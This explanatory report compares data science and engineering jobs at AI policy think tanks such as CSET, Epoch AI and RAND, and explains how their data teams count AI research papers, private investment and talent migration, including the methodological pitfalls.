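# Data science and engineering careers at AI policy think tanks

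## How do data jobs at an AI policy think tank differ from policy analyst jobs?

AI policy think tanks are research organisations that advise governments on artificial intelligence. Their policy analysts research questions, such as which companies sell AI to the Chinese military, and write up the answers for officials and legislators. Many AI policy questions depend on data that nobody publishes in usable form, such as how many AI papers a country produces, who invests in AI companies and where skilled people move. Some think tanks also employ data scientists and software engineers to build datasets that fill these gaps.

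The main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank within Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. It opened in 2019 and studies the security effects of AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), interim executive director Helen Toner writes that the founders wanted from the beginning to have a staff that combined data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise.

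CSET's data team consists of the data scientists, engineers, data research analysts and survey and translation specialists who build and analyse its datasets. The team maintains nearly 60 analysis-ready datasets, according to its web page, *Data*. It also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free public platform that CSET launched in 2022, with 10 tools and 8 open datasets as of September 2026. One tool maps the supply chain for advanced computer chips. Another, AGORA, collects more than 1,000 AI-related laws, regulations and standards.

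CSET's data team is small, with 12 people listed in September 2026: a director, a deputy director, four data research analysts (one of them senior), two data scientists, two software engineers, a machine-learning engineer and a translation manager. *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics*, a CSET slide deck from June 2024, put the data science and engineering team at 14 out of more than 60 staff. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, so they are weak evidence that the team has shrunk.

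Much of its work is bibliometrics, the measurement of research through data on publications, authors and citations. CSET keeps a combined database of more than 280 million scholarly articles for this work. Records reach a database like this through a data pipeline, a chain of programs that regularly fetches, cleans, joins and checks data. The team also has to do entity resolution, deciding which differently written names refer to the same organisation, person or document. Authors spell the names of their institutions inconsistently, and combining several sources makes the problem worse, according to the 2024 slides. The team also uses classifiers, models that assign items to categories, such as AI papers and non-AI papers.

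### Four CSET posts compared

CSET's job advertisements show most clearly who does what. In 2026 CSET advertised for a data scientist and, a few weeks later, for several research analysts, its title for the junior policy post. In the summer of 2025 it advertised for a data research analyst, who does quantitative work for one policy research area and helps write its publications. CSET's software engineer advertisement is undated, but a job board carried a close variant, Georgetown University's *Software Engineer, Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2025), in March 2025. In the table, SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and Python and JavaScript are programming languages.

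| | Data scientist | Software engineer | Data research analyst | Research analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | CSET, deadline 1 June 2026 | CSET, undated | CSET, deadline 2 September 2025 | CSET, deadline 6 July 2026 |
| Annual pay | $120,000–145,000 | $110,000–130,000 | $75,000–90,000 | $72,000–80,000 |
| Main duties | Build data pipelines; load datasets into Google's cloud service; design and test methods, including AI models, that improve the data; interpret results | Build websites, mainly for ETO; write pipelines, database queries and programs that collect data from web pages; test code and data | Lead the data support for one research area; choose sources and methods; make charts; write and brief | Review literature; conduct interviews; analyse datasets; co-write reports; prepare briefings |
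| Experience | 2+ years of quantitative analysis (graduate coursework counts) | 3+ years in software engineering or data science | 3–5 years of relevant work, with 2+ in quantitative analysis (coursework counts towards this part) | 2+ years in research and policy analysis |
| Required skills | SQL, Python, shared code platforms, cloud computing | Python, JavaScript, SQL, version control, automated tests | SQL, Python, data visualisation, writing and presenting | Spreadsheets, familiarity with one statistical program or language, writing |
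| Reports to | Director of Data Science and Research | Director of Data Science and Research | Deputy Director of Data Science and Research | The lead of a research area |
| Applicant submits | CV, cover letter, code sample; take-home coding exercise after a phone screen | CV, cover letter, code sample; take-home coding exercise after a phone screen | CV, cover letter, writing sample, code sample | CV, cover letter, writing sample |

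Pay differs more by engineering skill than by whether the job involves data. A data scientist starts $40,000 above the top of the research analyst's range. A data research analyst, who must know SQL and Python and works on the data team, starts only $3,000 above a research analyst, and CSET asks data research analysts for more experience.

Data jobs do not pay more than policy jobs at every level of seniority. In October 2026, the 80,000 Hours careers page *Georgetown University, Center for Security and Emerging Technology* listed $160,000–190,000 for a policy post leading CSET's research on national security applications of AI, which is more than the data scientist post pays. Georgetown's official pay bands are a poor guide to pay in either kind of job. Its band for the software engineer post in March 2025 ran from $66,783 to $126,720, while CSET's own page lists a minimum of $110,000.

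### Where the jobs overlap

Policy jobs at CSET also involve data. CSET expects research analysts on every subject to "build and analyze datasets" and to make charts with guidance from the data team. However, it only prefers that applicants know SQL, and it doesn't ask them to submit code. So for most analysts, the quantitative work is probably spreadsheets and basic statistics on data that someone else has prepared.

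Data research analysts also combine data work with policy analysis, but they start from the data side. CSET calls the role a "bridge" between its data and analysis teams and asks the holder to write for its publications and contribute to briefings in Washington. When Georgetown University advertised for senior data research analysts in June 2025, it wanted people who could design their own projects with little supervision and had already published at least three papers comparable to a CSET data brief, alone or with others.

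Data scientists also do some of the writing. Their duties include research design, drawing inferences from data and presenting findings to policy audiences. The software engineer's post is the only one of the four whose listed duties include no policy writing; the closest is documentation. It is therefore probably the wrong post for a strong programmer who wants to influence an argument, though it pays far better than the two analyst posts.

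Data staff also speak to the media. CSET's annual report quotes what Jacob Feldgoise, a senior data research analyst, said in the *Wall Street Journal* about the demand for computing power. Deputy director Ronnie Kinoshita has talked to NPR about data centres.

### One project from question to publication

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines which organisations supply AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and how far newer civilian suppliers have joined the traditional state-owned ones. Cole McFaul was a senior research analyst, Sam Bresnick a research fellow and Daniel Chou a data scientist. They do not say who did which step, so readers can only infer the division of labour from the job descriptions.

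The work began with defining an AI-related contract notice, which mostly takes subject knowledge. A notice counted if it might involve developing or deploying AI systems, hardware that could incorporate or enable them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. The definition excluded medical systems. People then drew up a list of Chinese keywords and used it to pull possible candidates from the PLA's published notices.

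The team then classified the candidate notices, the kind of task that CSET lists in its data scientist job description. One test checked each project title against longer lists of AI and non-AI keywords. In the other, OpenAI's language model gpt-4.1-mini judged whether the notice met the definition. The team accepted the result if the two tests agreed, and otherwise a human annotator read the document and decided. This left 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024. Human review mattered because the AI keyword list includes words as general as "data", "software" and "server", which on their own would let in many notices for ordinary office equipment.

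The same model extracted the title, value, winner and other bidders from each notice, and staff checked a subset by hand. McFaul and colleagues call the annotation accurate but give no error rate in their description of the method.

The researchers then had to match suppliers to their parent organisations. At first, 439 organisations appeared to have won at least two contracts. The researchers looked up each one's website and business registration, and where a company named a parent organisation, they credited its contracts to the parent, which reduced the number to 338. This step is tedious, but it changes the results because a conglomerate with ten subsidiaries would otherwise be counted as ten smaller suppliers. It also requires people who read Chinese and know how Chinese companies describe their owners, so it is hard to classify as either data work or policy work.

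Analysts had to work out what the numbers meant. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report state ownership. Yet 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The paper therefore reports that old suppliers still lead and that new ones matter. It cautions that public notices leave out classified purchases and cannot represent everything the PLA buys, and that many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

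Two named outside scholars and one anonymous reviewer read the draft before publication. Ben Murphy, the data team's translation manager, helped with translation, and a fact-checker, an editor and a designer worked on the text. An arithmetical error still got through. The paper reports a 16 per cent rise in notices from May–December 2023 to the same months of 2024, but the increase from 1,039 to 1,249 is 20 per cent. The error doesn't harm the argument, but it illustrates why CSET includes code and data reviews in the duties of its engineers and data research analysts.

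### What the advertisements mean for a candidate

The formal experience requirements are lower than the salaries might suggest. Applicants for the data scientist post need two years of quantitative work, which can include graduate courses, and CSET encourages people who are unsure whether they meet every requirement to apply anyway. The March 2025 copies of the software engineer advertisement list four years of experience, while CSET's page lists three. None of the four posts requires more than a bachelor's degree. Applicants must, however, submit a sample of finished work. For the two engineering-heavy posts, the sample must be code, and applicants later complete a coding exercise.

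Work authorization and location rule out more candidates than experience does. CSET will not sponsor a work visa for any of the four posts, so candidates must already have the right to work in the United States. It also pays nothing towards relocation. Every post with a stated work mode is hybrid. The data scientist post is labelled "Hybrid 2 Days", data research analysts must come to the Washington office two or three days a week, and Georgetown University's *Software Engineer* lists the same two or three days for the engineer.

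The money for a data job may come from a grant for a specific project. CSET told data scientist applicants in 2026 that they would contribute to a new project on better bibliometric data, ways to spot emerging areas of science, and improvements to the Map of Science, the ETO tool that groups research articles into clusters. It did not name the project, but the description closely fits Project Atlas, for which CSET won $2 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. CSET's *Project Atlas* describes three tracks of work for the data team: extracting better information about publications, building prototypes for particular uses, and sharing the results. The team plans to use large language models for much of the extraction. CSET also promises a companion Map of Patents, new measures of how people apply science, and methods that summarise research and predict which areas will grow.

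CSET does not say that the data scientist's job ends when the grant does. Still, at the advertised salary, $2 million would cover 14 to 17 years of one data scientist's pay, and much less after benefits, overheads and computing costs. Several people are also already working on the project. Other support runs for shorter periods. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a general grant of $275,000 in October 2024, which covered 12 months and would have paid about two data scientists. Candidates would do well to ask at interview how long the post is funded and what happens afterwards.

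Openings are also rare. In May 2026, CSET sought a UX engineer as well as the data scientist, offering $115,000–135,000 for the engineer to study how people use the ETO websites and then rebuild them. By October, CSET had no vacancy for a data scientist or an engineer. Its one advertised Atlas post was a research assistantship for students taking a master's degree at Georgetown. Because the team has only about 12 people, someone who wants the data scientist job may wait a year or more for it to come up.

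### Similar employers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, is the closest alternative to CSET for someone who likes building public datasets. CSET mostly collects data on AI papers, patents, contracts and workers, while Epoch also measures the AI models themselves. Epoch AI's *Software Engineer, Benchmarking*, an advertisement from June 2026, describes a job building and running benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. The job pays $125,000–200,000 and is fully remote. Epoch can hire in many countries, so it is a realistic option for people excluded by CSET's visa rule. Late in 2026, Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* listed an opening for an engineer for cybersecurity benchmarks, whose duties include securing the test environment so that a model cannot escape from it.

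Epoch also draws the line between data and analysis differently. Epoch AI's *Researcher / Senior Researcher* describes a role in which the same person may estimate which chips are in a data centre, maintain the dataset and write the report, for $115,000–185,000, or $168,000–300,000 at senior level. Job titles in this field are a poor guide to duties. Epoch AI's *Data Scientist*, for example, describes a part-time contract at $30–40 an hour for reading papers and financial disclosures and recording the details accurately. At full-time hours, that would come to roughly $62,000–83,000 a year, comparable to research analyst pay at CSET.

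RAND, a large American policy research organisation, hires engineers for security-heavy work at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND's *AI Security/Biosecurity Engineer, Center AI, Security, and Technology* (2025) advertises for people who can take complete charge of sensitive data infrastructure. CSET's engineers spend much of their time making data public, but RAND's focus on protecting it. The job had an extendable two-year term and paid $118,500–261,400 depending on level. The equivalent policy job, advertised in RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), has a three-year term and pays $110,900–183,300, and applicants send a writing sample.

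At RAND, the minimum salary for policy staff is within $8,000 of the minimum for engineers. At CSET, the gap between research analysts and engineers or data scientists is $38,000 or more. Seniority explains part of the difference. RAND wants its policy staff to have a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's with five, while CSET will consider research analysts with a bachelor's degree and two years' experience.

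Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report of statistics about AI. An undated HAI advert for the Index seeks a programme manager to plan the report and raise funds, at $139,741–179,496. The job involves little technical work. Another undated advert, from the institute's Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is closer to a data job. The *Indicators Economic Data Analyst*, paid $91,644–171,069, joins payroll records, census data and job postings to measure AI's effect on employment and wages, and needs strong SQL and Python and some econometrics. Stanford is more open than CSET about how long the jobs last. The data analyst's term is three years, renewable, and the programme manager's is two, with renewal dependent on "programmatic need and funding".

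## How do data teams count AI research?

CSET's data team counts each country's AI papers using the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), its combined database of scholarly articles. For 2019–2024, the Research Almanac, a public tool that ETO builds on the MAC, lists 459,932 AI articles for China, 261,681 for the United States and 186,797 for India. The team has to decide which records describe the same paper, where the authors worked and whether the paper is about AI, and each decision can change the totals.

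### From raw records to one paper in one country

ETO's *Documentation* of the MAC lists five sources. The Lens is a commercial database, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are large open ones, and Papers with Code covers machine learning. The fifth is arXiv, an open repository where researchers post preprints, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Data pipelines collect new records every week, although the sources update anywhere from daily to quarterly. The pipelines sometimes pause because a supplier has changed its data or an automated check has failed, and the team must fix the problem.

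The same paper often appears in several sources. To find the copies, a program first normalises each title and abstract, which means stripping out accents, punctuation, numbers, web formatting and spaces. "Réseau-Net 2: Faster Training" becomes "ReseauNetFasterTraining", so a stray hyphen in one source no longer hides a match. The program treats two records as the same paper if any of these conditions holds:

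- They match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper.
- They match on one of those four and also on the year or the authors' surnames.
- Their combined titles and abstracts have almost identical digital fingerprints, and the year is the same.

Blank fields never count as a match. The program also leaves out records whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than 10 times, because these repeated values are mostly short or generic and cause false matches.

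Suppose Okafor and Lindqvist post a preprint, "Sparse Routing for Small Language Models," to arXiv in 2022. A journal publishes it in 2023 with a new DOI, a rewritten abstract and a longer reference list. The program merges the two records because the title and surnames match, even though the year and DOI differ. The merged record keeps the earlier year, 2022, and the later abstract. For the place of publication, the program uses whichever name comes last alphabetically. If the journal were *Acta Informatica*, the record would list arXiv, and the paper would look as if no journal had accepted it.

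If the authors had also changed the title, only their surnames would match, and the paper would probably count twice, once in 2022 and once in 2023. The program could also merge separate papers by mistake. Because it strips out numbers, "Part 1" and "Part 2" of a study by the same authors would have the same title and count as one paper. CSET chose its rules by testing variants on pairs of records that people had checked, so such errors are presumably uncommon, but the documentation gives no error rate.

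The next step is entity resolution, which identifies the organisation each author belongs to. The same company can appear as "Google", "Google UK" or "AI Team - Google Research". CSET's program takes the affiliation as the source recorded it and tries to link it to the Research Organization Registry, a public list that includes each organisation's country. If the registry has no entry, CSET's own model identifies the country if it can. Even so, 28% of the distinct organisations in the MAC have no country, and 21% of articles have no author data, so those articles can't be credited to any organisation or country. The program also doesn't group subsidiaries under a parent company, so a large company's total can be too low.

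Data teams assign a paper to the country where its author worked when it came out, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's counts, explains that a paper with authors in two countries counts once for each, a method called full counting.

### Four ways to find AI papers

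Deciding which papers are about AI is harder, because there is no agreed list of AI journals or topics. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compares four methods that CSET had used. The comparison is out of date, since CSET has changed both its data sources and its clusters, but it is still the best evidence of how much the method matters.

A keyword search selects papers whose title or abstract contains a term from a list. CSET staff compiled 104 English and 35 Chinese terms in 2019 and 2020. The English list includes "neural network" and "machine translation", but not "transformer" or "language model", which are now among the most common terms in the field. It also includes "hierarchical model", which statisticians use for work unrelated to AI.

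Another method compares a paper with descriptions of research fields. A program converts each description, drawn from Wikipedia and the academic sources it cites, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does the same for the paper. The usual measure of similarity between a paper's embedding *p* and a field's embedding *f* is cosine similarity, (*p* · *f*) ÷ (|*p*| |*f*|), which approaches 1 as the texts become more alike. A paper counts as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning is among its three highest-scoring subfields.

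The arXiv classifier learns from the subject tags that authors give their arXiv papers and volunteer editors correct. CSET treated papers in six of these subjects, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics, as examples of AI and trained a language model called SPECTER to recognise similar papers elsewhere. The classifier only works on English text, but the team can retrain it as researchers tag new papers, which takes much less effort than revising a keyword list.

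The last method used research clusters, which are groups of publications that an algorithm put together because they cited one another. If most of the papers the method could check in a cluster looked like AI research, the method counted every paper in the cluster as AI research. It could therefore count papers in languages that the other methods handled badly.

Two measures describe how well such a method works:

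precision = relevant papers selected ÷ all papers selected

recall = relevant papers selected ÷ all relevant papers

If a method selects 100 papers and 80 are about AI, its precision is 80%. If there are 160 AI papers in total, its recall is 50%. Schoeberl and colleagues measured recall on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and both precision and recall on arXiv papers. They then ran each method on about 72.6 million publications from the whole corpus.

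| | Keywords | Field similarity | arXiv classifier | Research clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on conference papers | 50% | 44% | 81% | 76% |
| Precision on arXiv papers | 79% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Recall on arXiv papers | 62% | 64% | 87% | 72% |
| AI papers found in the corpus | 2.5 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 1.7 million |
| Share with a Chinese affiliation | 44% | 41% | 38% | 35% |
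| Share with a US affiliation | 13% | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Changing the method alone could therefore have moved China's share by nine percentage points, while barely changing the American share. This is partly because Chinese text appeared in 26% of the keyword results and 19% of the classifier's.

Methods with similar totals can also select different papers. Field similarity and the arXiv classifier found almost the same number, but only 56% of the papers on each list were also on the other. Together, the four methods selected 5 million different papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000, or 12%.

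The arXiv classifier did best, though the tests favoured it. Its training data included many of the conference papers, and the clusters relied partly on an earlier version of the same classifier. But the conference test counted every missed paper as an error, even when the paper was hardly about AI, such as a study of the Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese, which is more accurate but less consistent than using one method for both.

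The arXiv-trained classifier did worse in a later test. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) reports that it found 73% of a smaller set of papers from the same 13 conferences. A version trained on labels written by OpenAI's GPT chatbots found 82%, but its precision on its own test data was only 70%. ETO's documentation still describes a classifier trained on arXiv labels.

### Asking a language model

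*Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead of training a classifier, to find papers on two newer topics, the development of large language models (LLMs) and the design and manufacture of chips. With one prompt, the model summarises a paper's title and abstract in a sentence that covers its motivation, problem and methods. With a second prompt, it receives only that summary and classifies the paper as concerning LLM development, chips or neither. The team had to label far fewer papers than it would have needed to train a classifier.

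To save work, the model only processes papers that pass a filter. For chips, at least one of a paper's three main disciplines must be chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science. The process selected 1,198,381 chip papers published since 2010, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.73.

A reader can use these two figures to correct the count. Multiplying it by precision (1,198,381 × 0.86) removes the papers that don't belong and leaves about 1.03 million. Dividing that by recall (1.03 million ÷ 0.73) adds the papers that the model missed and gives about 1.41 million. If the test sample is representative, the published count is about 15% too low. The same calculation lowers the count of LLM papers from 58,764 to about 51,700, because precision was 0.88 and recall was 1.0.

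That perfect recall calls for caution because LLM papers are rare. A random sample may contain only a few, and finding all of them is weak evidence of high recall. Aiken and colleagues don't report the sample's size. If they drew it only from papers that had passed the filter, the recall figure doesn't account for any LLM papers the filter wrongly removed. The correction also needs a separate test before it is applied to a single country, since the model may well do better on papers from some countries than others.

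### When people disagree about the definition

Measuring precision and recall requires knowing the right answers. For AI safety, ETO had to write its own definition, which is roughly research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition includes explainability, bias, robustness to unusual inputs and alignment with human values. It usually excludes public policy research and most work on privacy. It would also exclude an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments.

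ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one as AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them using the same written definition. ETO reports that the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time, which means they differed on roughly 64 papers. Even that agreement rate overstates how clear the definition is, because two people guessing at random would sometimes agree.

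The resulting classifier has a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%. Better software could improve these figures only to a point, because the staff would disagree about some of the papers counted as errors. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that safety made up only 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. A definition of safety focused on the long-term risks of advanced AI would give a smaller figure, and one that included policy research would give a larger one.

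### Research clusters and the Map of Science

Someone has to name a topic before a team can count the papers on it. Clusters help teams find topics that nobody thought to name, such as predicting air quality with machine learning. ETO's Map of Science shows each cluster as a dot, with its main authors, organisations and growth.

Until December 2025, the clusters depended on citations alone. As ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains, this sometimes put unrelated papers together just because one happened to cite another. The new clusters also use the similarity of titles and abstracts. ETO's *Documentation* of the clusters describes the procedure:

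1. Build a network in which both citations and similar text link papers.
2. Temporarily set aside papers that are too recent or have too few citation links.
3. Run the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Drop links that make the groups change from run to run, then run the algorithm again.
5. Break up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and move each paper to the remaining cluster with which it has the strongest connection.
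6. Attach the papers that were set aside in the same way.

This produces about 91,000 fairly stable clusters, but the stability makes new technologies harder to find. A paper must be more than 1,000 days old to help shape a cluster, which for the December 2025 update means it came out before about March 2023. Newer papers can only join clusters formed by older ones, so a topic that emerged after that date probably has no cluster of its own. The clusters also can't show how a field has changed, because each update builds them from scratch and the new ones do not correspond to the old.

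The Map's labels also need careful interpretation. ETO's *Documentation* of the Map states that the AI filter returns any cluster in which at least 10% of the last five years' papers are about AI, so most of the research in an "AI cluster" may be about something else. A newer Gemini model writes the cluster titles and summaries, and staff check only some of them for invented content.

### Why the numbers keep changing

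Much of the data team's work is maintenance, and it can change figures that people have already quoted. In October 2025 CSET replaced its suppliers' affiliation data with the results of its own entity resolution. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but some publication counts fell because the new program corrected earlier mistakes. A user who compared downloads from before and after the update might have thought a country had published less.

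The same update removed Web of Science, a commercial database, as part of a move towards open sources. The MAC lost roughly 7% of its publications as a result. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on the totals. The work also left many of ETO's tools without new data from around late 2024 to early 2025.

Counts for recent years are always incomplete because the sources take time to add papers. ETO's rule of thumb is to treat the latest two years as unreliable. An apparent drop in AI research in 2025 or 2026 would most likely be due to this delay.

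The most serious gap is in Chinese journals. In a 2022 brief, CSET said it had added China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese academic database, to get a broader view than mostly English-language sources allow. Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study* put CNKI's coverage at more than 90% of China's academic journals. In March 2023, CNKI told foreign subscribers that it would suspend several of its databases from 1 April. Han reported in *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* that CNKI's operator cited new Chinese rules on sending data abroad.

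CSET's work may have contributed to the restrictions. In May 2023 Bloomberg, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Beijing had limited foreign access to Chinese data partly because American think tank studies had alarmed officials. One of those studies was a CSET report that used thousands of purchasing records to examine the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips. CSET confirmed that it had used CNKI but said it did not know what had prompted the restrictions.

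University of California libraries later regained access to the suspended databases of dissertations, census data and statistical yearbooks, according to the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). Yet ETO still reports in its documentation that it can no longer get many Chinese journals. This may be because a library's right to let people read articles is not the same as permission to copy records in bulk.

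Because of this gap, the ETO Almanac counts only articles with an English title or abstract. This probably has a large effect on the comparison between China and the United States. In the 2023 comparison, which still included CNKI, the arXiv classifier found about 2.7 times as many AI papers from China as from the United States. In the current Almanac, the ratio is less than 1.8. It should have risen, because the Almanac covers later years, in which China's output grew by 119% and America's by 35%. The missing journals are the most likely reason it fell, although the corrected affiliations and other changes to the corpus may also have contributed.

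Figures for influential papers are also hard to compare over time. ETO's earlier analysis found that 36% of the most-cited AI articles of 2017–2022 had at least one American author and 31% had at least one Chinese author. The current Almanac gives 24% and 33% for 2019–2024. China's rise to first place may well be real, but the two periods share four of their six years, which makes a 12-point American drop suspiciously large. To measure the trend, an analyst would have to recalculate the figures for both periods with the same version of the MAC.

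## How do data teams measure AI investment and the movement of talent?

Many funding deals are private, and no register lists where AI researchers live, so data teams depend on commercial databases, online profiles and surveys to measure investment and talent. They have to estimate more of these figures than they do for research papers, which are public.

### Which companies and countries count

ETO's Country Activity Tracker (CAT) is a dashboard that compares countries' AI research, patents and private investment. Its investment figures come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and funding deals. In CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, which describes the method as of 2022, the team acknowledged that it knew less about how Crunchbase collects and classifies data than about the tracker's sources for papers and patents.

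There is no agreed definition of an AI company, so ETO uses a broad one. Under its current documentation, *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a privately held company counts if it meets either of two criteria. These appear to be keywords and industry tags, based on the summary in Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024). The 2022 method had three criteria: AI terms in the company's business description, Crunchbase's "artificial intelligence" tag, and at least one AI paper or patent in PARAT, a separate tracker of company activity.

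Once a company qualifies as an AI company, data teams count all the money it raises as AI investment. If a delivery firm advertises "AI-powered routes" and raises $50 million, the whole sum may count, even if the firm spends most of it on vans. Some of the measured growth in AI investment probably comes from companies that have started to advertise their use of AI.

CAT assigns each company to the country of its headquarters. Under the 2022 rules, it also assigns investors to the country where they, or the firms managing their funds, have their headquarters. A fund run from San Francisco therefore counts as American even if most of the people who put money into it are Chinese.

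Figures for cross-border investment need more care because investors rarely disclose how much each contributed to a joint deal. CAT therefore counts the deal's full value for every country whose investors took part. If American, Japanese and Saudi funds together put $90 million into a French company, CAT adds $90 million to the figure for each of the three investor countries. Adding up those figures would count the $90 million deal as $270 million.

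### Deals without a published value

Companies often don't disclose the size of a deal. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) says around 40% of the total is undisclosed, which presumably means 40% of deals. ETO publishes one total for disclosed investment and another that includes estimates for undisclosed deals.

Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate from similar cases. CSET's 2022 method used the median value of funding rounds at a similar stage, in the same country and year. Suppose three comparable companies disclosed rounds of $5 million, $8 million and $20 million, and a fourth disclosed nothing. The fourth round would be assigned the median, $8 million. If the largest round were $2 billion instead of $20 million, the median would still be $8 million (see table).

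| Disclosed rounds ($ million) | Median, used for the fourth round | Disclosed total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 20 | 8 | 33 | 41 |
| 5, 8, 2,000 | 8 | 2,013 | 2,021 |

The very large round multiplies the total by almost 50 but does not change the median. If CSET used the mean, it would value the undisclosed round at $671 million.

Giving every undisclosed round the median value can bias the total, however. If undisclosed rounds resemble disclosed ones, a few will be huge, and the total will be too low. If companies mostly withhold the amounts of small rounds, the total could be too high. There is some evidence from Europe that they do. Tech.eu's *Not disclosed* (2026), which covers all industries, found a published amount for 98.5% of Series A rounds, usually a company's first large venture investment, and for every round at Series D or later. The figure for rounds of all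 types was 88.2%, so the missing amounts must be concentrated in other types of round.

Disclosure also varies by country. Tech.eu found amounts for 90% of Finnish rounds but only 59% of Austrian ones. A ranking based on disclosed investment alone would therefore put Austria at a disadvantage.

Very large rounds are common enough to skew a whole year's investment total. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* covers 874 deals worth a record $33.1 billion in 2025. Three AI companies, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI, each raised $2 billion, together 18% of the total, but the number of deals was below the average of the previous five years. Someone who looked only at the total would see a boom, even though founders might have found it harder to get a first investor.

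### What private investment leaves out

CAT covers equity investment, in which the investor receives a share of the company. It excludes loans, grants, crowdfunding, all investment in companies listed on a stock exchange, and companies' spending on their own research and data centres. For example, if a listed technology company buys a $1 billion stake in a private AI company and spends $10 billion on a data centre, CAT records only the $1 billion.

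CAT also omits most state funding, because governments usually pay for AI through grants, public laboratories and contracts rather than equity deals. It does count equity deals by sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that governments own. A comparison of the United States and China based on CAT therefore leaves out much of the spending by American technology giants and by the Chinese state, and CAT can't show which omission is larger.

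The investment figures include mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, most of the money usually goes to the previous owners and not into developing AI, so a single large takeover can make it look as if new funding surged that year.

Two charts of the same CSET data can differ depending on how they adjust for inflation. Our World in Data converts the amounts into 2021 dollars using US consumer prices. This shows what else the money could have bought, but not how much AI it paid for, because the prices of some AI technology have fallen quickly.

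### How a move becomes data

Talent flow is the movement of skilled people between countries, universities and employers. Data teams can observe it through online profiles, degrees, surveys and the employers that authors name on their papers.

Data teams usually get workers' profiles from LinkedIn, the professional networking site. A member who changes their location from Paris to London counts as a migration, according to the OECD's *LinkedIn data*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, subtracts departures of AI workers from arrivals and expresses the result per 10,000 LinkedIn members in the country. If a country with 2 million members gains 900 AI workers and loses 600, its net flow is 300 ÷ 2,000,000 × 10,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 members. The measure misses people who move without updating their profile.

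Adjusting LinkedIn data for country size makes countries comparable, but it doesn't account for people who never joined. The OECD normally includes only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force. It also includes India because of its economic importance, but warns that the Indian figures may be less complete. China and Russia block LinkedIn, so its profiles are a poor way to study movement between the United States and China.

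Research papers cover China better than some other data sources do. If a researcher's 2022 paper names a university in Toronto and the next one, in 2024, names a company in Seoul, a program records a move from Canada to South Korea between those dates. This method can produce errors, because the 2024 paper may describe work finished in Toronto, the researcher may only have visited Seoul, or the program may have confused two people with the same name. Someone who takes a job at a company that publishes nothing no longer appears in the data.

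Neither profiles nor papers reliably show citizenship, so many studies use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. This method counts a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Michigan as American. This can lead to careless wording even in good work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that 42% of top AI researchers were "foreign nationals" working in another country, although it determined origin by undergraduate degree.

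### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, sampled researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It recorded where they earned their first degree, attended graduate school and worked. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share who had studied in China as undergraduates rose from 29% to 47%. The share working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

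These changes are large, but some of the shift may come from NeurIPS becoming bigger and slightly less selective. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, and its acceptance rate rose from 21.6% to 25.6%. The samples from the two years also contain different people, so they can't show whether any researchers returned to their home countries.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited the 675 researchers in the 2019 sample. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were then working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. If the 100 were a random sample, the true share who stayed would probably lie between 79% and 92%.

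This is strong evidence that the United States kept the people it already had, but it doesn't cover anyone who arrived after 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that fewer top Chinese researchers are coming to the country. A headcount also gives every departure equal weight, even though one of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

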